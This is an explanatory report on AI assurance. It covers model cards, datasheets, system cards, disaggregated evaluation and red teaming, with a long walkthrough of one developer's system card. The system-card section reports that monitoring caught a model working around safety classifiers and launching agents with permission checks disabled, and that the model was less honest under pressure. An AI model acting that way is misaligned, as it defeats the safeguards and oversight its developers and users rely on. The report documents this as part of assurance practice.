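# Model documentation and red teaming as AI assurance practices

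## What AI assurance is and where the two practices fit

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating how far an artificial intelligence (AI) system deserves trust. It serves those who will rely on the system, such as a hospital buying software that reads scans, a regulator, or the board of the company that built it. Businesses assessed risks, tested performance and audited compliance long before AI, but model cards and red teaming are newer. A model card is a structured document in which a developer states what a model is for, how the developer tested it, how it performed and which uses to avoid. Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail or cause harm, so that its makers can record and fix the weakness.

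According to *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), "assurance" began as an accountancy term, and fields such as cyber security later adopted it. The three verbs in the definition come from DSIT. Measuring means gathering quantitative or qualitative data on how a system works and what effects it might have in different settings. Evaluating means judging those findings against something agreed beforehand, such as a standard or a regulator's guideline. Communicating means sharing the results with the people who need them, through a report, a dashboard, a public statement or, eventually, a certificate.

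Assurance aims to create what DSIT calls justified trust, which is trust based on reliable evidence. Without that evidence, people may trust a system that doesn't deserve it or avoid one that does. A report that raises customers' confidence without giving them any evidence is marketing, even if it is called an assurance report.

### Models, systems and the companies behind them

An AI model is software produced by machine learning. It has learned patterns from examples, called training data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights. An AI system is the product that people use, and it contains one or more models. In DSIT's example, GPT-4 is a model and ChatGPT is a system that uses it. The difference matters because a system also has an interface, filters, standing instructions and often access to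 other software, any of which can make it safer or more dangerous than the model alone. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole.

To find out how well a model has learned, developers test it on evaluation data, examples that they kept out of training. If the two sets overlap, the model may simply have memorised the answers, and the score means little. A benchmark is a fixed set of evaluation tasks with a fixed method of scoring, so that people can compare one model with another. (Accountants and standards bodies use the same word more loosely, for any yardstick.)

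A developer builds a model or significantly extends the capabilities of an existing one, and a deployer puts the model to use. One company can be both, but an insurer that buys a chatbot for its website is only a deployer, and it depends on the developer for most of what it knows about the underlying model.

Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model as a frontier model if it performs no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks, so a model can lose that status without changing, as newer models improve. Some developers keep their models' weights private and sell access. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models. Outsiders can test an open-weight model without permission, but if they find a problem, the developer cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

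### Who assures what, and to whom

An assessment may cover the training data, the model, the system or the setting in which an organisation uses it. For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company itself as well, including its information security, its internal use of unreleased systems and how it makes safety decisions.

The developer, a tester it hires, or an independent outsider can assess an AI system. People in the field distinguish first-, second- and third-party assurance, but they disagree on the definitions. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of assurance as an emerging profession, classes an assessor under contract to the company as second-party and only one with no such contract as third-party. *Conformity assessment* (2020), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, instead bases the distinction on interest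 and control. A second party has a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser inspecting a supplier. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. A consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control remains first-party. A company's ordinary financial auditor, whom the company pays, is therefore second-party under the definition in *Going pro?* and third-party under ISO/IEC's.

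The contract test is the stricter one, which seems right for AI. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, outside evaluators of frontier models typically worked under confidential, custom contracts and depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. The developer can influence what even an honest tester in that position examines and whether anyone reads the result. So it makes sense to call a hired tester second-party and to keep "third-party" for a body independent of both developer and deployer. The literature is less strict. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" for both, and Groves and colleagues concede that the distinction is blurry in practice.

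Developers know how they trained a model and what went wrong along the way, while most outside evaluators get only the access any customer gets. This may be why developers form the largest group of suppliers in the UK's assurance market, 225 of an estimated 524 firms in DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups felt that assurance from a profit-seeking developer alone would not be trustworthy, though a sample of 35 people is thin evidence about the public at large. Accountants' own rules reflect much the same suspicion.

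### The five parts of an assurance

Any assurance needs a claim, agreed criteria, evidence, a competent assessor and someone who relies on the result. A financial audit has all five. A company's directors claim that it made a profit of £10 million last year. Accounting standards define what counts as profit. The auditor, a qualified accountant bound by a professional code of ethics, gathers evidence from contracts, bank statements and perhaps a count of the stock. Shareholders and lenders, who cannot go through the books themselves, rely partly on the auditor's report when deciding what to do with their money.

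This scheme regroups the elements of one that accountants apply to many things besides financial accounts, such as greenhouse gas statements and computer systems. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), lists those elements as a three-party relationship, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report. All of them are harder to supply for AI than for financial accounts.

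The IAASB wants a claim's subject matter to be something an assessor can identify and measure consistently. "Our model is safe" fails this test, while "Our model refuses at least 95% of the requests in this test set" might pass. But the second claim is much narrower, and a hurried reader can easily mistake it for the first.

The IAASB says that criteria should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, where "reliable" means that different assessors who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably similar results. The board's example is customer satisfaction. If one assessor counts the complaints a business resolved and another counts repeat purchases, they reach different verdicts on the same business. Many questions about AI, such as whether a system is fair or harmless, raise the same problem. Technical standards could settle some of them. DSIT wrote in 2024 that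 "without standards we have advice, not assurance", and in September 2025 the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* still described the standards for AI systems and their assurance as under development.

The IAASB cautions that more evidence may not make up for poor quality. For example, evaluators can learn less about a model from ten thousand easy questions than from a hundred well-chosen ones.

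No one has yet settled what makes an AI assurance assessor competent, and the field is far behind accountancy in this respect. The UK government thought competence would probably require some mixture of machine learning, law, governance and knowledge of standards, but said the right combination was unclear. It planned a consortium to draft a code of ethics and a skills framework. A consortium started work in June 2026 in partnership with BCS, the chartered institute for IT, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026).

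Finally, someone other than the party responsible for the claim must rely on the result. *The five elements*, a guide from the accountancy institute ICAEW, allows for assurance within a single organisation, where management is responsible for the operations and the board wants to know about them. A developer's in-house testers can therefore give assurance to the developer's board. If they report only to the engineers whose work they test, they are doing quality control, which is useful but isn't assurance.

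How much readers can rely on the result also varies. For what accountants call reasonable assurance, the assessor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the assessor does less work and states only whether anything came up to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. Readers tend to infer more than the assessor said. Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public takes an audit as a guarantee against fraud but auditors see their job as more modest.

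### The established processes

In a risk assessment, the assessor asks what could go wrong with a system, for whom, how badly and how probably. *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, finds that nearly all methods share most of the same components: identifying risks, ranking them, planning how to reduce them, arranging to monitor them and telling others the findings. DSIT gives the example of an online education company that wants to use AI to choose videos for its users. Staff discuss their concerns in workshops and fill in detailed questionnaires, then internal auditors quantify the risks and report to management. Much of this evidence is informed opinion. The ranking in particular depends on whose risks count, since a company worried about its reputation and a parent worried about a child would rank them differently.

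Performance testing measures how well a system does on a set procedure, such as how many tumours it finds in a set of scans and how many it reports that are not there. The result becomes useful for assurance once somebody compares it with a level agreed in advance. The idea transfers easily from older engineering. A developer of automated vehicles told DSIT's researchers that safety performance indicators "are the first things that people look at".

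In a compliance audit, the assessor checks whether an organisation follows its own policies, outside regulations and the law. In DSIT's example, a British manufacturer that uses AI in its production process wants to sell a new product abroad, so it hires a specialist firm to compare its products and procedures with the requirements in each market. Compliance audits tend to have the firmest criteria of the three established processes, because somebody else has already written the rules. Their value also depends on the quality of those rules, since a company can satisfy every one of them with a system that works badly.

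AI assurance also includes bias audits and conformity assessments. A bias audit examines a system's inputs and outputs for unfair differences between groups of people. DSIT describes a company that built a system to sift job applicants. Its outside auditor finds that the model favours candidates from a certain area, which could disadvantage people by ethnicity or age if those vary with address. A conformity assessment demonstrates that a product meets specified requirements, usually before it goes on sale, and often includes performance testing. Depending on the level of risk, an accredited outside body may carry it out and issue a certificate.

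### Where model cards and red teaming fit

Model cards and red teaming are much less familiar. Little more than a third of the business leaders in DSIT's 2024 survey knew either one. They also have narrower uses than their inclusion on lists of "assurance techniques" might suggest.

A model card is a way of communicating assurance, in which a developer makes claims about a model and summarises the evidence for them. (A system card, which developers publish with major new models, is a longer report on capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards.) The card usually has no assessor other than its author, and it often lacks agreed criteria too, since the developer chooses which tests to run and which scores to publish. The nearest equivalent in accountancy is a company's unaudited annual accounts. The next step would be what accountants call an attestation engagement, in which one party measures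 and reports and a separate practitioner checks whether the report is free from material misstatement. A model card gives such a practitioner something to check, but without that check the reader must rely on the developer's word.

Red teaming falls at the measuring end of assurance. Groves and colleagues define it as probing a system adversarially to identify potentially harmful outputs. It most closely resembles penetration testing, in which security specialists try to break into a client's computers with permission. Brundage and colleagues stress that penetration testing differs from a checklist because testers look for failures that nobody listed and combine small weaknesses into a large one. Red teamers look for the conditions under which a system fails, whereas performance testers measure how often it succeeds at its task under stated conditions.

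One successful red-team attack proves that a failure is possible, but a hundred unsuccessful ones may mean either that the system is robust or that the attackers lacked skill, time or imagination. A red team that finds nothing can report only that it found no failures. This resembles the wording accountants use for limited assurance, but without the planning and professional standards that support their conclusions. An attack also doesn't determine which failures are unacceptable, so someone has to decide that separately.

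Suppose a bank wants to buy a chatbot for its customers. The model card includes a claim that the underlying model declines to recommend particular investments, along with a test score. A red team hired by the developer tried 400 times to extract such a recommendation and succeeded 12 times. The bank now has a claim and two kinds of evidence, which is more than many buyers get. It still has to decide whether a 3% success rate is tolerable under its own risk assessment and its regulator's rules, and that will depend on whether real customers would ever push as hard as the testers did. It also needs an assessor who understands red teaming and does not work for the developer to judge whether the 400 attempts were any good, and it may not know where to find one.

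## How a model card is made

Researchers at Google proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019), recommending that anyone who releases a trained model attach a record of one or two pages. They wanted to clarify the model's intended uses and discourage people from using it where it works badly. With a card, buyers could compare models on fairness as well as accuracy, and people affected by a model could question it or seek a remedy. Companies had already released face-analysis software that made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Outsiders discovered this only after the products were in use, and any documentation that came with such models contained very little about their performance.

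Other researchers proposed documents for datasets and for whole AI services at about the same time. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the datasheet that accompanies every electronic component. They ask creators why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, and how they will distribute and maintain it. Creators should read the questions before they collect any data, so that they can still change their plans if an answer reveals a problem.

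*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a proposal from IBM, follows the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard, often based on its own tests. A FactSheet covers a complete service, which may combine several models, for example to transcribe speech and then translate it. The IBM researchers chose this scope because a system can be unsafe even when its components are safe. A model card covers only the trained model, though its author can attach a datasheet for the data.

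### The nine parts

Mitchell and colleagues divided the card into nine parts, which developers may adapt. Few people in a company could fill in all of them. *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical division of labour: a business owner asks for the model and states its purpose, a data scientist builds it, an independent validator tests it, and an operations engineer runs it and monitors its performance. The *Annotated Model Card Template* from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, adds a "sociotechnic", someone such as a lawyer, ethicist or rights advocate who can analyse how a technology affects society.

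The card opens with *model details*, which cover who developed the model and when, its version and type, how the developer trained it, and where to send questions. Whoever manages the project usually knows all this. A customer who hears of a fault needs the version number to check whether its copy is affected, and the developer's name may reveal a conflict of interest.

Under *intended use*, the developer lists the tasks and users the model is meant for and the uses that are out of scope. The business owner knows why the company wanted the model, while lawyers and ethicists are better able to foresee misuse. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea of listing out-of-scope uses from warning labels on food and toys. One example they give is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). A buyer should read this part first, because it can rule out a model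 before anyone looks at its scores.

*Factors* are conditions that could make the model perform better or worse. They include the kinds of people in the data, the equipment used, such as a camera, and the surroundings, such as poor light. The developer lists the factors it considers relevant, then those it tested, and explains any difference. The first list has to come from someone who knows the field where the model will be used, while the data scientist knows which of those factors are recorded in the test data. A deployer can compare the two lists to see which factors it would have to test itself.

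The *metrics* part sets out which performance measures the developer chose and why, how it estimated uncertainty, and where it set any decision threshold, the score at which an output counts as a "yes". A data scientist can calculate these, but the business owner, and arguably the people affected, should decide which error matters most. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the operators of a surveillance system may worry most about missing someone, while the people under surveillance worry about false alarms. They recommend that developers list all the error rates and say which ones they prioritized. Arnold and colleagues go further and would have a standard set the metrics and test conditions, because suppliers may pick flattering ones. That would be much better for a buyer comparing two products, since cards with different metrics can't be compared.

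Under *evaluation data*, the developer names the test datasets, gives reasons for choosing them and describes any preparation, such as dropping photographs without faces. The data scientist has this information, though a validator may have used a different dataset. Mitchell and colleagues want the test data to be public, so that others can repeat the test, and to include difficult cases. They suggest testing a model meant for a workplace with similar staff once on people like the staff and again on others, such as children and the elderly, for whom it may work less well. Readers have to judge from this part whether the scores will hold for their own users.

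The *training data* section should ideally be as detailed as the one on evaluation data, but the training data may be proprietary or covered by a non-disclosure agreement. In that case, "Model Cards for Model Reporting" asks for a minimum, chiefly how groups were distributed in the data. The people who assembled the data know this, though the legal department may decide how much to publish. A deployer can use the distribution to guess where the model is weak. If the training photographs include few older faces, it makes sense to test older faces first.

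*Quantitative analyses* are the results for each factor separately and in combination, with confidence intervals where possible. The data scientist produces them and the validator, if there is one, checks them. The buyer uses them to decide whether the model is good enough for every group it serves, or whether some group needs an extra safeguard such as human review.

Under *ethical considerations*, the developer records any use of sensitive data, whether the model bears on decisions about health or safety, and any harms the team foresaw and what it did about them. If the team considered a harm but could not work out how likely it was, it should say so. Hugging Face assigns this work mainly to a role it calls the sociotechnic. A deployer can use the entries directly in its own risk assessment.

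Finally, *caveats and recommendations* cover remaining issues, such as groups missing from the test data, further tests needed in light of the results, and what an ideal test set would contain. The people who ran the tests know these issues best, so their entries give a deployer a starting point for planning its own trials before launch.

### Breaking down the results

The results are supposed to come from disaggregated evaluation, which Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, define as assessing and reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people. Suppose that 90% of the cases in a test set come from one group, for which a model is 97% accurate, and 10% from another, for which it is 75% accurate. The overall accuracy is

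0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 75% = 94.8%.

In a test of 1,000 cases, the model makes 27 errors on the 900 people in the larger group and 25 on the 100 people in the smaller one, so a member of the smaller group is more than eight times as likely to suffer an error. A buyer who sees only the overall accuracy of 94.8% will probably be satisfied, because that figure doesn't show the difference between the groups.

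Breaking the results down by one characteristic at a time can still hide a gap. For example, a model might be 95% accurate for younger women and older men but 75% accurate for older women and younger men. If the four groups are the same size, accuracy is 85% for men, for women, for the young and for the old. The gap appears only when the results are broken down by age and sex together.

Mitchell and colleagues call for this kind of intersectional analysis and illustrate it with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, which the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw later made well known. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were White, and the Black factory workers were men.

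Small groups give uncertain results. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* test cases right, a common approximation puts the 95% confidence interval at *p* plus or minus 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so halving the interval's width takes four times as many cases. For the larger group in the example, with 900 cases, the interval is 95.9% to 98.1%. For the smaller group, with 100 cases, it is 66.5% to 83.5%, which is wide, but the gap between the groups is still clear. If the test set had only 200 cases, the smaller group would have 20. Getting 15 of them right would again be 75%, but the interval would be 56% to 94%, so the model might be little better than a coin toss for these people or nearly as good as it is for everyone else.

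Intersectional analysis makes the shortage worse. Dividing those 100 people by sex and five age bands leaves about ten in each subgroup, so a single error changes a subgroup's accuracy by about ten percentage points. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox, attaches a confidence interval to every result and lets the user exclude subgroups below a chosen size. Excluding them prevents false alarms but also removes the smallest minorities from the report. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) keeps small subgroups by estimating their performance with a regression model instead of calculating each figure separately. It reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 cases. Collecting more test cases is a simpler solution if the developer can afford it.

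A developer also has to know who belongs to which group. Mitchell and colleagues prefer labels that people chose for themselves, and they want any label based on appearance marked as such. Many companies have neither kind of label, and collecting them raises privacy problems. This may be one reason developers so often leave out disaggregated results. Hugging Face recommends these results in a section of its template but notes that developers mostly use that section for aggregate benchmark scores.

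### The two sample cards

Mitchell and colleagues wrote two example cards. One describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its intended uses include finding smiling photos automatically and describing pictures to blind people. Emotion detection is out of scope, because the people who labelled the training photographs judged only whether a face appeared to be smiling. The researchers tested the model on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and broke the results down by age and gender.

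They reported four error rates. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it misses. The false discovery rate is the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the equivalent share for its "not smiling" labels. Overall, the rates were between 4% and 14%. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, meaning that many of the older men whom the model labelled as smiling were not. The false negative rate was higher for men as a whole. The researchers suggested training the model further on pictures of older men, and warned that it might not suit a diverse audience.

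The result for older men needs careful interpretation, because a false discovery rate depends partly on how many people in a group smile. Suppose a model catches 90% of smiles and wrongly flags 10% of unsmiling faces in every group. If 50 of 100 people are smiling, it labels 45 smiling faces and 5 unsmiling faces as smiling, a false discovery rate of 10%. If only 20 are smiling, it labels 18 smiling faces and 8 unsmiling faces as smiling, and the rate rises to 31%. A reader can check the group's false positive rate to tell whether a high false discovery rate comes from the model wrongly flagging more unsmiling faces or from fewer people smiling, which is a good argument for publishing all four rates.

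The card also discloses gaps in its testing. It lists race and skin type as relevant factors because both were known sources of unequal errors in other face software, but the model was not tested for either because CelebA has no labels for them.

The other card describes a classifier, developed by Google's sister company Jigsaw, that scores how likely people are to find an online comment toxic. The researchers used templates to build test sentences that differed only in the identity group they mentioned. They then measured how well the model separated toxic from harmless comments for each identity word. Version 1 did badly on several, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". Version 5, released after Jigsaw's team had worked on the problem, performed much more evenly across the words.

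Some users had already noticed the fault in version 1, so the card confirmed a known problem. Still, it suggests that a routine test before release could have caught the fault, which was the authors' point. Neither card is evidence that an ordinary developer with a deadline and a product to sell would choose tests as revealing as these. The authors conceded that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its writer's integrity.

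### Where the format strains

Both sample models do one job. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that the developer of such a model can test it against a clear objective, using held-back data with known outcomes. A general-purpose model that drafts letters, writes code and answers medical questions has no single objective, and its developer can't list all its uses. *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025), a study of how developers document generative models, finds two common responses to this problem. Some developers ask specialists such as lawyers to help set boundaries. Others write very little about intended use and expect deployers to take responsibility for the consequences. One participant had earlier built a model to detect empathy in text and recalled that its proper use had been easy to define.

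The list of factors becomes unmanageable for the same reason. Age and skin type are obvious factors for a smile detector, but a chatbot's performance may vary with language, dialect, subject and length of conversation, and with every combination of these. One way to avoid this problem is to document a use instead of a model. *AI Cards* (2024) proposes a format for a single intended use of an AI system, including its context and how the organisation manages the risks. This restores the definite purpose that the original card was based on, but it moves much of the work to the deployer, who may know little about the model.

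Models also change after someone writes their cards. A card for version 1 of the toxicity classifier would have misled anyone using version 5. Arnold and colleagues wanted a new version of a service's FactSheet after every change to the service, and they would let suppliers add test results but never remove any. Even an unchanged model can become less accurate as the data it receives drift away from its training data. The operations engineer is likely to notice first, and the card's readers will learn of it only if that engineer has some reason to tell the card's author. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* reports complaints from a user study that it is hard to check whether a card is up to date.

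A model card is harder to write when the model was built from older ones, as many are. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) used a well-known classifier of positive and negative text as a test case and found that it involved three models. The first was a general language model, the second was a smaller version distilled from it, and the third was the second model tuned for the task. It was unclear how much about the first two belonged on the card. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a less visible case, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs or preferences. Developers rarely disclose this in any standard way, so a deployer can't tell where a model's refusal behavior came from.

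Some parts of a finished product fall outside the model card, such as the filters and standing instructions that a deployer adds. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, compares a model to an engine, which needs the rest of the car to go anywhere. The system cards that some large developers publish cover some of these parts. *What You Prompt is What You Get* (2026) adapts the model card into a "prompt card" for the instructions alone, on the grounds that they have become part of how a system behaves.

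### Tools and newer formats

Writing a good model card is slow, so Google released its Model Card Toolkit in 2020 to speed it up. *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* (Fang and Miao, 2020) describes how the software works. The toolkit starts from a schema, a fixed list of fields that a computer can read. It fills in what it can from the records of the training process, such as the number of examples in each class and the model's performance. The developer chooses which charts to display, then adds the intended uses, limitations and ethical considerations by hand.

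Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want dataset creators to reflect on their work. The Toolkit's division of labour seems a fair compromise, since copying accuracy figures into a table involves little reflection. The objection is stronger against programs that draft entire cards from papers and code. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for that task.

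Google handed the Toolkit over to volunteers, as codesue announced in *Model Card Toolkit is now part of TFX Addons*, a notice on the code-sharing site GitHub. The last change to the code was in July 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, and the owner closed the project to further changes in September 2024.

The Toolkit's schema survives in CycloneDX, a format for software bills of materials (inventories of the components in a product). The format's model card fields derive from the Toolkit's, according to the technical documentation *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.ModelCard*. CycloneDX 1.7 became an international industry standard in December 2025 as Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). The format therefore has a better chance of lasting than a tool that relied on one company's interest.

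Machine-readable cards are most useful for tracing which models a model was built from. In an example from CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*, the record for a text-to-speech model names the model it was built on and links to that model's card. A company with hundreds of models could search such records for every product built on a faulty model, which would take weeks with documents written for people. Cards on Hugging Face already combine text for people with a block of metadata for programs. A program can check that a field is present and correctly formatted, but that check won't catch a vague statement of intended use.

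Interactive cards are for readers who aren't specialists. Crisan and colleagues designed one that let users try their own sentences, upload their own data and define new subgroups to test. They interviewed 30 people in two rounds, first experts and then analysts who use models at work without formal training in machine learning. One expert called the standard card "fantastic for an engineer" but was unsure what the engineer's client would need. Another wanted the card to suggest which subgroups to look at, since people without training may not know what to ask. The researchers hoped that trying out the model would encourage "productive skepticism", so that users would probe its weaknesses before trusting it. Their evidence is what people said while using prototypes, so it doesn't show whether an interactive card leads anyone to choose a better model. An interactive card also costs more than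 a page of text, because the developer has to keep a working copy of the model online.

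## What published model documentation tells and leaves out

The model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 was a page or two long and suited a model with one task. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a *GPT-4 System Card* of about 60 pages. Most of it covered the harms testers had looked for and how far OpenAI had reduced them through further training and measures outside the model, such as usage rules and monitoring. Other large developers now publish similar documents, called either model cards or system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 uses both names in the corrections at the front, where one correction changes "model card" to "system card" and another, made four days later, refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card".

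The purpose of the documentation changed along with its length. A model card helps someone unfamiliar with a model decide whether it suits a task, while a system card mainly explains why the developer considered the model acceptable to release, and with which safeguards. Buyers can learn a lot from a system card, but they have to search it for what they need.

### One system card, part by part

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is just over 200 pages. Both names refer to the same model, with the same weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in risky areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the version released in November.

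| Part of the September card | Pages | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | Training data, crowd workers, usage policy, how Anthropic ran the tests |
| Catastrophic risks | 31 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, harm from misaligned behaviour |
| Cyber | 14 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, strength of the safeguards |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political and social bias |
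| Agentic safety | 13 | Misuse of the model as an agent, malicious instructions hidden in what it reads |
| Alignment | 49 | Deception, cooperation with misuse, ability to evade oversight |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's apparent preferences and signs of distress |
| Capabilities | 40 | Scores in coding, mathematics, professional work, health care and many languages |

The release decision depends largely on thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for catastrophic risks. A model crosses the first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon.

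Some of Anthropic's criteria for CB-1 are numerical. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. In a third test, it had to design DNA fragments that would get past DNA synthesis companies' screening. It met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, far short of even the "low concern" level. Human experts also worked with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, one chemist gave it 0, and nobody gave it 4, the rating for a world-leading expert.

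Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed CB-1 but had not crossed CB-2, because it rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. The company therefore released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version. The documentation is useful here because readers can follow this reasoning and disagree with it. The release decision is the weakest step, because Anthropic gives plenty of evidence for its claim but states only part of the criterion for judging it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November card, agrees with the same decision about the newer model but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what higher score would have changed it.

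The card also includes unflattering findings. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and it was less honest under pressure. While Anthropic's staff were using it, monitoring caught rare cases in which it worked around safety classifiers or started other agents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that this model, tested without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

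Anthropic says much less about how it made the model. It describes the training data in one paragraph, which mentions public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and then explains how its web crawler behaves. Mitchell and colleagues had asked for at least the distribution of groups in the data. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the June version's card "lengthy" but lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

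The contents list has no heading for intended use either, although a buyer should read that part of a model card first. Anthropic refers readers to its separate Usage Policy for prohibited uses and the requirements for high-risk ones. The bank that wants a customer chatbot would have to piece together an answer from that policy and several chapters of the card, which few people will do. The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was 319 pages long. Even a regular reader of these documents admits to skipping parts of it in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong.

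Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and outsiders contributed some. METR (2026), an evaluation organisation, drafted its own summary for the Opus 5.5 card. Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the result.

### Short, late and missing cards

Other developers publish less. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's, but still concluded that the model was unlikely to pose big new risks. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published in April 2025, was six pages long and kept close to the older headings, such as training data, evaluation, intended use and limitations. TechCrunch reported in *Google's latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say* (2025) that the card did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's own rules for catching dangerous capabilities. A buyer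 could read the card quickly, but nobody could use it to check whether Google had been right to release the model.

The Gemini card was also late. Google had opened the model to the public about three weeks earlier, and told TechCrunch that it considered the release "experimental" (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025). OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same month without a system card, and said that the model was not a frontier model and would not get a card (TechCrunch, *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card in August. Before the card came out, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results.

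These replies have some basis, since a developer can't write 200 pages about every minor release. But Google's and OpenAI's both depend on a label the developer gives its own product. The public could use the "experimental" Gemini just as they could a finished model. GPT-4.1 would probably have counted as a frontier model under Brundage and colleagues' definition, which allows a lag of up to a year. A card published three weeks after a model's release also can't help anyone who had to decide about the model in the first week.

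### What ordinary cards contain

Most published models come from people with no safety team. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least. In an experiment, the researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found that adding them was moderately correlated with a rise in weekly downloads. That gives developers a selfish reason to write cards, but the sample is small, and downloads don't show whether users chose well.

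*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), a later and much smaller study, found the same imbalance in 100 Hugging Face model cards. More than 90 covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65 mentioned safety evaluation and about 60 mentioned bias, often in a vague sentence or two. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information on how to use the model, so readers comparing models may have to look for the same information under different headings.

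Mamirov and colleagues then scored 50 models automatically. Their software searches the web for documents about a model, and three language models vote on whether each topic is covered in detail, merely mentioned or absent. Topics are weighted, with critical risks and safety evaluation making up 45% of the total. Scoring all 50 models cost less than three dollars. The largest developers scored about 80%, and smaller ones between 40% and 65%. The biggest gap was in tests for deceptive behaviour, worth four points per model, where the models lost 148 of a possible 200 points.

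Some of those lost points may not matter. The 50 models included vision models, and a program that labels photographs doesn't obviously need a deception test or a section on chemical weapons. The scoring also measures only completeness, so documentation that is detailed but false would still get full marks.

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of what popular models have in common. It started from 2.67 million public models on Hugging Face and kept the 66,909 that were at least six months old, of a reasonable size and liked by at least two users. It compared the most popular tenth with the least popular 80%, once by downloads and once by likes. Popular models had longer cards, more code examples and more links to papers and code. When popularity was measured by downloads, a program trained on 31 such features could tell a popular model from an unpopular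 one about 86% of the time. File counts and model size also helped it do this, so documentation was only part of the pattern.

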